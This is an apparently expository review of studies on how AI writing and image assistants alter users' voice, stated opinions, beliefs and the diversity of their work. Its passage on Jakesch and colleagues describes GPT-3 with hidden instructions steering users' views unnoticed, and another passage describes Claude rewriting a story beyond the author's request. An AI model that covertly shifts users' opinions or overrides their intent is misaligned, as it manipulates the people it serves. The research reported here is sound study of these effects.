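The instruction was better at preventing the models from adding words than from removing them. It more than halved the increase in emotional words, but the models still removed nearly as many first-person pronouns and small connecting words as they did without it. The exception was contractions, whose average decline almost disappeared.

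Small changes like these can alter how a story feels. When GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", the facts stayed the same but the speaker sounded more composed. When given the ordinary prompt to improve the story, the models also used fewer words like "because" and more phrases like "looking back", which can give a narrator hindsight they never expressed.

One of Claude's rewrites strayed far from the author's voice despite a request to preserve it. The author had described cheering up a stranger online and feeling "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude changed this to "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy", though the author had never said they weren't proud. Claude seems to have treated the request for voice as permission to make the story more literary.

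The 13 features are only a proxy for voice, and none of the original authors judged the rewrites. The study also tested only a single sentence of instruction. A writer who lists the phrases to keep, or gives other examples of their writing, might get better results.

Some evidence suggests that giving an AI tool examples of a person's writing helps them feel that the resulting text is their own. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write three professional documents using an editor that suggested one sentence at a time on request. For half the participants, the editor adapted its suggestions to a short sample of their earlier writing. This group rated their sense of ownership 0.43 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 than the other group did. They also used more of the AI's text, by about five percentage points. The two groups' quality ratings were almost identical,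 so those ratings alone would not have shown the difference in ownership.

Participants still felt less ownership in the two tasks with AI than in the one without, by 0.85 to 1.03 points. That comparison is weaker because participants always wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with an AI "coach". People may feel less attached to a proposal or a cover letter than to an email. The comparison between adapted and ordinary suggestions doesn't have this problem, because both groups wrote the same three documents.

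### Recording an opinion before the model writes

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, recorded what people thought before AI helped them write. They asked 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom to respond to three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of three models then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

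The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and mostly lightly. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own. Saving effort is unlikely to explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Their writing also seemed clearer and much more informative. But when asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make them seem more extreme, writers gave an average rating of only 35 out of 100.

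This seems to contradict the trial on money and happiness, where heavy AI use was associated with neutral essays, but the tasks were different. Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position to argue, while participants in the happiness trial could give it an open question. A model may argue a stated position more forcefully than its author would, yet give a balanced answer when it isn't assigned a side. The studies also used different models and different ways of judging an opinion.

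The distortion was smaller when the person wrote a full paragraph first, but readers still formed a different impression. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the person gave the model only a rating, 6.0 when the model improved a finished paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

Röttger and colleagues measured each shift from the writer's own paragraph, which may not have conveyed the writer's opinion perfectly. Someone with a strong view might express it timidly, so a more forceful version could be closer to what they meant. In just over half the cases where people preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. Comparing readers' impressions with the writer's original rating would help show when the AI version was closer to the writer's opinion.

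The researchers also tried to reduce the distortion. Warning a new group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred the AI version. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no statistically significant difference to the shift towards extremity, which was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it.

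A more elaborate method did reduce the shift, from 7.4 points to 3.4. The team trained a program to predict how readers would interpret each paragraph, had the model write several versions, and chose the one whose predicted stance was closest to that of the writer's own text. But people preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because it also sounded less clear and confident. A developer guided by user preference would therefore have picked the version that distorted users' opinions more.

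### Suggestions that change what writers believe

A model may also change what its user thinks. The best-known test is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people in the United States were asked to write a short online post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two received sentence suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Participants saw the suggestions in grey as they typed and could accept them one word at a time.

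Independent judges labelled each sentence in the finished posts. People were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media was good if they had the favourable assistant, and that it was bad if they had the critical one. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, so they hadn't simply accepted whatever the model wrote. The effect was strongest among people who finished quickly, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

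In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Both assistants shifted opinions in the direction of their suggestions by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half their effect on the posts. The assistants probably led some people to write things they didn't quite believe, and led others to adopt some of the views they had written.

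Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, because people might then have felt committed to their answers. They assigned people to the assistants at random, so they could still measure the average effect, but they couldn't tell which individuals had changed their minds. At the end, they asked participants what they had believed before the task, and the assistants had slightly shifted even these recollections. Studies that ask people afterwards what they had originally wanted may have the same problem.

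Most participants didn't notice the influence. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. This makes it hard to say whether they would endorse the change. Some might, because they may have learned a good argument, but the researchers would have had to reveal the hidden instructions and ask again to find out.

The experiment used an old model with deliberately strong instructions and surveyed participants soon after they wrote. It shows that suggestions can change opinions, but not how much an ordinary assistant changes them or how long the change lasts.

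Later studies had similar results. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2024 that biased autocomplete suggestions changed people's attitudes on societal issues. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, describes another experiment in which suggestions, especially whole paragraphs, influenced opinions.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) concludes, from records of 1,291 writing sessions and other evidence, that people using an opinionated assistant move from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the ones it offers. A writer could therefore reject many suggestions and still write mostly about topics the assistant raised.

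### Why a good suggestion can be the wrong one

A suggestion can be clear, graceful and accurate and still not be what the author was going to say. Researchers often evaluate writing assistants by asking people or models which text is better. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the match with the author's intent separately, with one score for whether a writer would accept a suggestion and another for the work needed to fix it afterwards.

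Their acceptance score checks first whether a suggestion is grammatical and follows from the text so far, then whether it matches the author's style and meaning. A suggestion counts as accepted only if it passes every check. The editing score gives more weight to correcting a fact or rewriting an idea than to changing a few letters. In records of real writing sessions, the editing score tracked editing time better than standard measures of textual similarity did.

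The researchers tested several models at 1,688 points in 60 human-written articles and used what the author wrote next as the correct answer. GPT-5.1 did best, but passed all the checks only 19.6% of the time when it could draw on earlier suggestions and the responses to them. Its rate was 23.6% for scientific writing and 14.1% for creative writing, where a passage can continue in many more ways.

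Thirty people then used GPT-5.1 in a live writing tool. They accepted 19% to 28% of its suggestions, depending on how much the tool adapted to them. The same capable model wrote every suggestion, so poor quality is unlikely to be the only reason people rejected most of them.

The automatic acceptance score is a rough guide at best. It matched the decisions of expert judges 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model that applied the checks. But two judges who both reject most suggestions will often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the score's agreement with the experts was only 0.15 to 0.25.

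Using the author's next passage as the correct answer also counts every welcome surprise as a failure. If the concert organiser were writing a programme note, a suggestion she hadn't thought of but was happy to keep, like the street lamp in her poster, would score badly. The method measures how well a model predicts what an author would have written alone, which is close to the first gap but is a poor measure of the present one.

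Acceptance in live use has the opposite problem, because people can accept text that doesn't match what they meant. The people who preferred AI versions of their political opinions accepted texts that made them seem more extreme, which most of them said they didn't want. A writer may also accept a sentence because it is good enough, or because reading it changed her mind.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. *Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) describes a writing game in which a small model suggests the next word and the player is supposed to avoid it. One mode visibly penalizes players for using a suggested word, and the other blocks the word. The 74 players made 214 submissions, and in 73.8% of them the player never tried to use a suggested word.

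Edwards and Togelius think this shows that people will readily do without AI suggestions when a tool doesn't encourage their use. That may be true, but the players were following the rules of a game, so their refusals are weak evidence of what they prefer. The study also didn't assess whether the rejected words would have made the writing better or worse.

The game also doesn't show whether a player copied a word or had already planned to use it. Attempts to use suggested words were more than six times as common in explanations as in creative answers. Players may have wanted more help with explanations, or the model may have been better at predicting the words they already had in mind. Some players said they replaced suggested words with synonyms or changed the sentence. They may have given up the exact word they meant, and a judge who saw only the finished sentence couldn't know this.

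## Experiments on whether people's work becomes more alike

If an AI assistant nudges many writers towards its own suggestions, their work should become more alike. Researchers call this homogenization. They can measure it from finished works without asking the writers what they meant, so it is only indirect evidence about intent.

Suppose four organisers want posters at 1, 3, 7 and 9 on the loudness scale from 0 to 10. They all use the same image generator and end up with posters at 4, 5, 7 and 8. The average difference between two posters is 2.3 points, about half the 4.7 points between the posters they first wanted. If the organisers still want what they wanted at the start, their posters miss by 1.5 points on average. If their intentions changed to match the posters, the same posters are what all four now want.

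If the same four posters are handed out in reverse order, the person who wanted the quietest gets the loudest. The set is exactly as varied as before, because diversity depends only on which works exist. But fit also depends on who gets which one, and the posters now differ from what people originally intended by 4.5 points on average.

Works can also resemble each other in ways their makers don't mind. If all four posters use the same typeface and none of the organisers cared about the typeface, the resemblance does them no harm, although the town's noticeboards may look duller.

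### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, reported the result that later studies try to explain or reverse. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI, a second could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Writers couldn't copy and paste the ideas, which were three sentences long. About 88% of writers with the option requested at least one.

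Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing about the AI. A story's usefulness meant how suitable and publishable it seemed. The researchers measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 100 by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group.

| Compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
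| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The AI's ideas improved individual stories for readers but made the stories as a set less varied. The increases in similarity were less than a point out of 100, but the scores of people writing alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 11% and 9% of that range. This comparison is rough because the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

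The ratings rose most for people who had scored low on a short test of creativity. AI ideas made little difference for the highest scorers. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, since each writer has a reason to use the AI even if readers have less variety to choose from when every writer does.

Stories by people with access to AI were about 5% closer to the first AI idea they received than stories written alone were to a random AI idea on the same topic. The writers with access evidently built on what they saw. But many probably had no story in mind when they asked for an idea, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the AI drew them away from a story of their own.

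Participants also could not tell the model what they wanted. Every request on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same prompt, so some similarity among the ideas was likely. Later experiments gave people a larger role.

### One person in a chain of AI writers

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested at which stage of writing a person's contribution has the most lasting effect. They passed each story through six stages: plan, draft, review, revision, second review and second revision. A different contributor handled each stage, saw the original writing prompt and the latest material, and tried to make the story as creative as possible.

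People filled every stage in some chains, and GPT-4 Turbo filled every stage in others. In the rest, people filled one role and the model filled the others. The researchers removed 40 stories over suspected AI use or copied material. The final data came from 333 people and covered 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately.

A separate group of 227 readers rated the stories' overall creativity from 1 to 7, with four readers per story. None of them were experts. The researchers adjusted these ratings for length, because longer stories tended to score higher. They measured diversity as

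$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \text{average similarity}$$

where the similarity is between a story's embedding and those of other stories from the same prompt, the same kind of chain and the same stage of revision.

All-AI stories averaged 5.10 for creativity and 0.19 for diversity, while all-human stories averaged 4.35 and 0.53. In two of the AI chains, a researcher treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Given the same prompt, one human chain wrote about an AI's happy awakening and another about scientists who feared it.

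Adding people to one role changed the diversity of the final stories by very different amounts:

| Role given to people | Human turns per chain | AI stages after the last human turn | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 5 | 0.358 |
| Write | 1 | 4 | 0.278 |
| Review | 2 | 1 | 0.214 |
| Revise | 2 | 0 | 0.401 |

(One sentence of the paper gives 0.401 as the figure for reviewing, but the rest of its results show that it belongs to revising.)

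Surprisingly, most of the variety survived when humans did the planning, even though this case had the most AI stages afterward. Drafts from human plans were initially about as diverse as drafts by human writers. Over the two AI revisions, diversity fell by 0.04 in the chains with a human plan and by 0.076 in those with a human draft.

The likely reason is that AI revisers tend to reword a story's sentences but keep its characters and events, which make up most of a plan. Li and colleagues had another language model, Grok 4.6, label the changes in the all-human and all-AI chains. Paraphrasing made up 44% of the AI's operations and adding detail another 10%. People more often removed parts of the story or changed the role those parts played. Someone who drafts from an AI's plan starts with a more typical plot, and much of what they add is wording that the AI later replaces. But the labels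 don't cover the mixed chains, so this explanation is inferred from how people and AI behaved separately.

Human reviewers added almost no diversity, because AI revisers mostly ignored their advice. Human revisers added the most, partly because no AI stage followed them. Revisers also had two turns per chain while planners had one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the amount of human work.

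Li and colleagues describe a loss of creativity when people did the revising. Final stories from those chains averaged 4.54 for creativity, the lowest of the four mixed conditions, while stories with human reviewers averaged 5.33. This interpretation fits the lower ratings of all-human stories. After correction for the number of comparisons, though, the mixed conditions did not differ significantly from each other or from the all-AI chains. With 22 to 24 complete chains per role, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

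The best role therefore depends on what someone values. The researchers put creativity and diversity on a common scale, written $Z$, and gave diversity a weight $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$U = u\,Z_{\text{diversity}} + (1-u)\,Z_{\text{creativity}}$$

Human review scored best when $u$ was below about 0.2, planning when it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and revision when it was above 0.5. The formula has no term for how closely the result matches what anyone intended.

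For example, in one of the human chains, a draft described a young man sleeping on a bench, and the next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI waking into consciousness. The creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Readers preferred the new version, and it fitted the writing prompt better, but it was no longer about the young man. If the draft's author had meant it to be about him, the revision failed by that author's own standard.

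Li and colleagues also tried making the AI more random and giving it different personas. Both raised the diversity of its stories, though not to the human level. The study used only one model, which was old by 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

### Rewarding people for being different

People in an experiment may accept an AI's first draft because they want to finish and collect their fee. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) changed what participants stood to gain. In one trial, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera.

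They randomly assigned half the participants in each trial to write alone and half to write with GPT-5 mini, which they could prompt as they liked, up to 15 times. Within each half, they also randomly assigned the reward. One group heard that only the most original entries would earn a bonus. The other heard that everyone whose work met a standard of technical quality would earn one, and that originality wouldn't count. The two groups thus differed in whether they were competing as well as in what they were aiming for. (In the end, everyone who finished got the same bonus.)

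Most participants with access to AI asked it for a complete draft, including 91% of those writing stories. These first drafts were very similar, and many began with "I woke up in" or introduced the narrator in the same way. But few people kept them unchanged, and the texts grew more varied during the session. In the story trial, the two reward groups began to diverge after about 12 minutes, when many participants had moved from requesting drafts to editing. The reward therefore seems to have changed what people did with the AI's text more than what they first got from it.

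To measure the recovery, Jo and Raghavan calculated how much of the drafts' extra similarity remained at the end:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{final}} - D_{\text{alone}}}{D_{\text{draft}} - D_{\text{alone}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average similarity between texts in a group: final texts written with AI, texts written alone, or first AI drafts. If $R$ is 1, people's work stayed as uniform as the drafts, and if it is 0, it ended up as varied as the work of people writing alone. With one common embedding model, the results and their 95% margins of error were:

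| Task | Rewarded for originality | Rewarded for technical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Short story | 20% ± 18 | 32% ± 19 |
| Product pitch | 19% ± 23 | 68% ± 21 |

In three of the four groups, people removed roughly 70% to 80% of the excess similarity. The originality reward made a clear difference to the pitches on six of the seven embedding measures. For the stories, most measures showed a difference in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. Across both trials, work done with AI was still significantly more uniform than work done alone in 19 of 28 comparisons.

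### Editing the text or prompting again

Jo and Raghavan think people's own editing accounts for much of this recovery and prompting for less, though they can't give an exact split. In the story trial, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts than those rewarded for quality, without a clear gain in diversity. In the pitch trial, people rewarded for originality put barely any extra effort into prompting, but their work was much more varied.

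In the pitch trial, people rewarded for originality kept less of the AI's text. The researchers searched each final pitch for three-word sequences that had first appeared in an AI reply and not in the prompt that produced it. By this measure, the typical pitch was 67% AI text in the group rewarded for originality and 87% in the other group. In the story trial, where the researchers counted ten-word sequences, people who kept little AI text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone.

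However, people chose how much of the text to keep, so this comparison, like the one with heavy AI users in the essay trial, may partly reflect differences between the people. Prompting also played a part. In the story trial, 23 people asked for at least three complete drafts, and their new prompts and edits to the text moved successive drafts closer to the kind of story people wrote alone.

Participants with more experience with AI tended to keep more of its text, which made their work more alike. Frequent AI users had no advantage in the image recreation experiments.

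The originality reward slightly lowered the pitches' technical quality, as judged by GPT-6 Luna using the same rubric participants saw. But pitches with the same quality score were still more varied in the originality group, so worse writing alone doesn't explain the extra variety.

People's comments on their drafts relate more directly to intent. One wrote that the AI's text "wasn't very satisfying or quite like what I had hoped for". Many others, even those who kept most of it, described adapting it to their own voice or taste. As they moved away from the common draft, they probably also brought the text closer to what they wanted.

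The reward for originality, by contrast, paid people to differ from each other, regardless of what they wanted to write. A participant who had planned a quiet story about a family dinner might have added a time machine to win the bonus. That would make the group's stories more diverse, but it would also take this story further from what the participant had planned.

The design of the tool can matter as well as the reward. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared chatbots that take the lead with ones that let the person lead. A version that prompted reflection and let people lead improved the quality of their ideas while preserving diversity and people's sense of ownership. A second experiment with 640 people replicated the findings.

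### What happens when nobody steers

For comparison, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran an experiment without people in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, and a second model, LLaVA, described it in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt. The researchers repeated this 100 times from each of 100 deliberately varied prompts, at seven levels of randomness, for 700 runs.

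One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red. Other runs ended with pictures of stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or palatial interiors. The researchers call the results "visual elevator music". Adding randomness made each step less predictable, but the runs still led to much the same subjects.

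They sorted the 700 endings into 12 groups, using a statistical rule to choose the number. That number is uncertain, because the same rule gave 14 to 20 groups when they analysed each level of randomness separately. The evidence for the drift is stronger, since it also appeared in shorter sets of runs with 16 combinations of image and description models. In those runs, the choice of description model affected the size of the steps far more than the choice of image model.

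These were older models with a tight word limit, and the instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may have encouraged dramatic scenery. Hintze and colleagues couldn't compare longer descriptions fairly, because their similarity measure behaves differently with texts of different lengths.

The loop also keeps no record of its starting point, so by the time the library appears, nothing in the system indicates that the picture was supposed to show a prime minister. The all-AI writing chains included the original prompt at every stage, and their stories stayed close to their first drafts. A person can also keep the work tied to its starting point by remembering what the picture was for. Hintze and colleagues suggest that human feedback would help preserve variety, but they didn't test this by adding a person to the loop.

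Diversity also fell in the all-human writing chains, by 0.11 between the draft and the second revision, a larger drop than in any of the chains that mixed people and AI. Some convergence may therefore come from passing work along and revising it, whether or not AI is involved.

### Whether practice helps

If people's own revisions do the most to make work differ from the AI's typical output, it matters whether they keep revising. In *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation*, Luan, Kim and Zhou (2025) studied people working with AI on one task after another. In their first study, about 80 people used AI to solve ten problems in turn, such as how to save water or keep a park free of litter. In the second, 166 people handled three personnel problems at an imaginary steel company. Raters judged how new and useful the solutions were.

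The pairs did not improve with practice. Their creativity fell over the first three problems of the first study, but it did not change significantly over all ten problems or over the three in the second study. The University of Cambridge, where Kim works, says in its summary that the teams "became less creative over time", which only the first of these results supports.

The time people spent developing ideas jointly with the AI did decline. In one sample exchange, a participant working on the first problem asked ChatGPT to expand on one of its suggestions and then compare it with another. By the third problem, the same person asked only for a list of recommendations. Solutions tended to be more creative when people did more joint development. In the second study, refining an idea seemed to account for this, but exchanging feedback alone did not.

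In a third study, Luan and colleagues gave some participants a page of advice between tasks, telling them to pick a few ideas and then combine, reframe, trim or expand them with the AI. The advice improved creativity on later tasks. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers controlled who got the advice.

Each round was a new problem, so the lack of improvement doesn't mean that repeatedly revising one work is useless. If anything, the results favour revision. The researchers measured creativity, not similarity or how well the results matched people's intentions. But participants refined less as the rounds went on, which suggests that regular users may keep more and more of the AI's first answer.

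### Plans recorded before the AI wrote

None of these experiments tested whether the finished work matched what its maker had intended, although two recorded plans that would help test this. Doshi and Hauser asked writers whether the story reflected their own ideas, but only after they had written it. Luan and colleagues set the problems themselves and didn't record what solutions people had in mind beforehand. The image loops involved no people, so there were no intentions to compare the images with.

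In the writing chains with a human planner, the planner wrote down an intention before the AI wrote anything. Li and colleagues report that most elements of the plan survived, which is encouraging, but they didn't score each final story against its plan or ask the planners whether the story was what they had imagined.

The story trial by Jo and Raghavan came closest. Before anyone had access to AI, each participant had up to five minutes to outline a main character, setting, conflict, resolution and plot, and the outline stayed on screen while they wrote. The researchers used these outlines only to check that the groups were equally diverse at the start. They could also compare each story with its own outline. If $X_i$ is person $i$'s story, $O_i$ is that person's outline, $S$ is a measure of similarity and $n$ is the number of people in the group, one simple score would be

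$$\text{fit}_i = S(X_i, O_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(X_i, O_j)$$

The second term is the story's average similarity to other people's outlines, so a bland story that vaguely resembles every outline would get no credit for doing so. If people with AI scored lower than people writing alone, the AI would have widened the first gap. If they scored the same but their stories were more alike, the added similarity would probably be in things the outlines didn't specify, such as style.

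A five-minute outline captures little of what a writer intends, and writers who thought of something better halfway through would score badly even without AI. The group that wrote alone would show how often that happens.

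## Records of real use, interviews and surveys

Outside experiments, the evidence comes from records of what people typed and from what some of them later told researchers. These sources cover far more people and more natural tasks than the experiments do. But people rarely write an outline before they open a generator, and nobody gives them a target to match, so the records usually begin with the first prompt, after the person has already reduced an intention to words.

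### Successive prompts on Midjourney

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) studied prompts that people typed into a public Midjourney channel on Discord between January 23 and March 1, 2023. The researchers dropped prompts that included pictures or weren't in English, which left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 people.

They then had to work out which prompts were attempts at the same picture. Someone who changes "kids" to "a kid" in a school yard may be adjusting the composition or describing a new scene. The researchers put two consecutive prompts in the same *thread* if one contained the other or if they shared enough words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two prompts, the condition is

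$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} > 0.3$$

This rule agreed well with the researchers' own sorting of 500 prompts, but it groups prompts by wording, not intention. When sorting by hand, the researchers treated "the flash run" and "the flash, ezra miller, speed force" as attempts at one picture of a superhero. Those prompts share only 2 of their 7 different words, or 0.29, so the rule would separate them. It would also separate the organiser's prompts if she gave up on her lawn and asked for a golden trumpet instead. Her change of mind would then appear as two unrelated projects, so the threads tend to leave out the largest cases of intent drift.

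The rule produced 107,051 threads with an average of 1.58 prompts each. Only 645 threads, or 0.6%, had ten or more prompts, and the main results on how prompts change come from those. Over the first ten prompts, people wrote longer prompts, used longer sentences and repeated more words. They also used a larger share of what the researchers call "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which many users believe improve a picture but describe little of its content. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, went down.

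Most of the same features distinguished the more successful prompts. Midjourney returned four images for each prompt, and users could ask for a larger version of any of them (upscaling). They did this for 25% of prompts.

| Average for each prompt | Upscaled | Not upscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Share of magic words | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. A program that saw only the prompt guessed correctly 58% of the time whether the user had upscaled an image, compared with 50% by chance.

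Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations for the trends. Users may see from the images that they left out details and add them to later prompts, which would account for the longer prompts and more complex sentences. Or users may learn the kind of language that Midjourney handles best, which would account for the magic words and the repetition. The researchers think both happen but don't estimate how much each contributes.

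Adding details could also explain the trend in perplexity, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity. But some long prompts got shorter, and threads ended at about the same length whether they started long or short. This fits the second explanation better, since people who were only adding missing details would have had no reason to cut anything.

A third possibility is that people changed their minds about the picture. One of the sample threads begins with a logo of a walking tiger. Two prompts later the tiger is running, and in the next prompt it is jumping with its mouth open, in gold and black. The prompts don't show whether this person wanted a leaping tiger from the start or decided on one after finding the walking tiger dull.

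The recreation experiments showed that people can learn which phrases a model responds to without changing what they intend. But this learning affects their prompts, so developers who train a new model on upscaled images and the matching prompts may teach it to favour phrases that people adopted only because the old model responded to them.

### Follow-up requests in writing

*Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) examined what people ask for after a chatbot's first draft. The study used about 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o sorted the follow-up messages into types. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

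The common follow-ups were restating or expanding the request, asking questions about the draft, asking for more versions, and changing the draft's style or content. Each appeared in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions. Most of the patterns the researchers found consisted of one type of follow-up, and sessions had only two follow-ups on average, so long exchanges with many kinds of revision were unusual.

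People asked for different things depending on what they were writing. A seller of handmade shoes asked for an eye-catching email subject and then for ten more. People often asked for more options in this way with names, titles and slogans, where they probably had no particular phrase in mind and hoped to recognise a good one. With cover letters and speeches, they more often added facts that only they could know, such as a skill or a personal story. Those additions fairly clearly closed the first gap, because people had the skill or story before they saw the draft. In fiction, people added plot, which they may have had in mind all along or thought of while reading the draft.

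Restated requests are harder to interpret. The user may have worded the request badly the first time, the model may have failed to follow a clear request, or the user may now want something else. Mysore and colleagues couldn't ask the users why they restated their requests, and they call for research into the reasons.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes students sending long series of messages to adjust one passage. One student wrote, "dont say improved, make it like worked or somethin better". The student had evidently not thought to rule out "improved" until ChatGPT used it.

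Many people also start with their own text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, classified a large sample of conversations. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about two-thirds of the writing tasks involved changing text the user had supplied rather than creating text from scratch. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of all use over the period studied.

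A draft is much better evidence of intention than a prompt, because it shows what the person managed to say alone. Researchers could compare drafts with ChatGPT's versions, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with student essays. That wasn't possible in this study, because an automated system sorted the messages and, as the HBS AI Institute at Harvard notes, nobody on the team saw them. The two-thirds also includes translations and summaries, and the original text may have been someone else's.

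### Why people stop

A log ends when the user stops typing, but it doesn't show why. The result may be right, good enough or hopeless. Suppose the organiser makes another attempt only if she expects it to be worth the trouble. If $g$ is how much better the poster could get, $p$ is her estimate of the chance that another attempt will achieve this, and $c$ is the cost of trying, she stops when

$$p\,g < c$$

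With invented numbers on a common scale, three very different evenings end the same way:

| Why she stops | $g$ | $p$ | $p\,g$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poster is nearly perfect | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| It will do, and the print shop is about to close | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| It is wrong, but she thinks the model can't do better | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In all three cases, the log contains a last prompt and nothing after it. The number of attempts doesn't help much either, because someone may stop early after a lucky result or after losing confidence in the tool.

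Upscaling is some evidence of satisfaction, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that people also upscale images that are so bad they're funny. Threads averaged 0.4 upscaled prompts, so at least 60% of them had none. Those users may have given up, been happy with the small version, or just been playing. Written feedback is rarer. Each kind of explicit praise, complaint or courtesy appeared in only 1% to 5% of the Copilot and WildChat sessions. Mysore and colleagues also excluded sessions with a single message, so their data leave out people who accepted or abandoned the first draft without replying.

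People may also continue their work in another tool. Cavallin and Spagnol (2026), in *When Designers Sweat*, recorded the screens of 16 professional designers who had an hour to design an immersion blender with whatever tools they liked. Designers who kept rewording a prompt without success often switched tools. One generated images in Adobe Firefly and then fixed the hands in Photoshop. In Firefly's own log, that session could look like a success or a failure, although the designer was only partway through the job.

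The recordings also show why a small number of attempts proves little. Cavallin and Spagnol report that designers with at most one bout of repeated rewording had average scores of 4.0 or higher out of 5 from expert judges, while those with four or more averaged 3.1. But two of the four designers with none scored only 3.2 and 3.6. Three of those four had used AI mainly to check their ideas, so they had little chance to get stuck on an image. The designer with the lowest score had many bouts of rewording, but also used a free image generator that couldn't keep the blender consistent from one view to the next. The rewording may have resulted from the weak tool as much as it caused the low score.

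A tool could settle some of this by asking users at the start to write a sentence about what they want, and asking them why they are stopping when they close it.

### Whom the researchers asked

Interviews and surveys at least let researchers ask people about their reasons. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* covers artists and hobbyists who were learning image tools. Cavallin and Spagnol interviewed the designers whose screens they recorded and gave them questionnaires. Anthropic (2025) had its own model, Claude, interview professionals about their use of AI. Broadbent (2026) surveyed students at the Politecnico di Milano for *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students*.

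| Study | Who took part | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|
| *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* | 8 people interviewed, 159 surveyed and 17 given tasks, found through a university, personal contacts and social media | Simon Fraser University, with Canadian public research funding |
| Cavallin and Spagnol | 16 designers found through social media and professional networks, all regular AI users who thought AI relevant to design | Researchers at universities in Venice and Turin |
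| Anthropic | 125 creative professionals in a sample of 1,250 | Anthropic, which sells Claude |
| Broadbent | 280 students at one design school who completed a questionnaire | A member of the school's own design department |

None of these is a random sample of people who make things with AI. The Venice study excluded designers who had tried AI and decided against it, so any frustration it found came from people who viewed the tools favorably.

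Anthropic used an unusual method in which Claude conducted the interviews. According to Anthropic, its researchers set the questions and goals and revised an interview guide that Claude had drafted, and Claude also helped analyse the conversations. This allows far more interviews than a small team could hold. But people may be more polite about AI when an AI is asking, and Anthropic makes both the product and the interviewer and produces much of the analysis. ETCentric's *Anthropic Interviewer Explores Claude Users' Views About AI* notes that the company wants the feedback partly to improve its products.

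### Blaming the prompt

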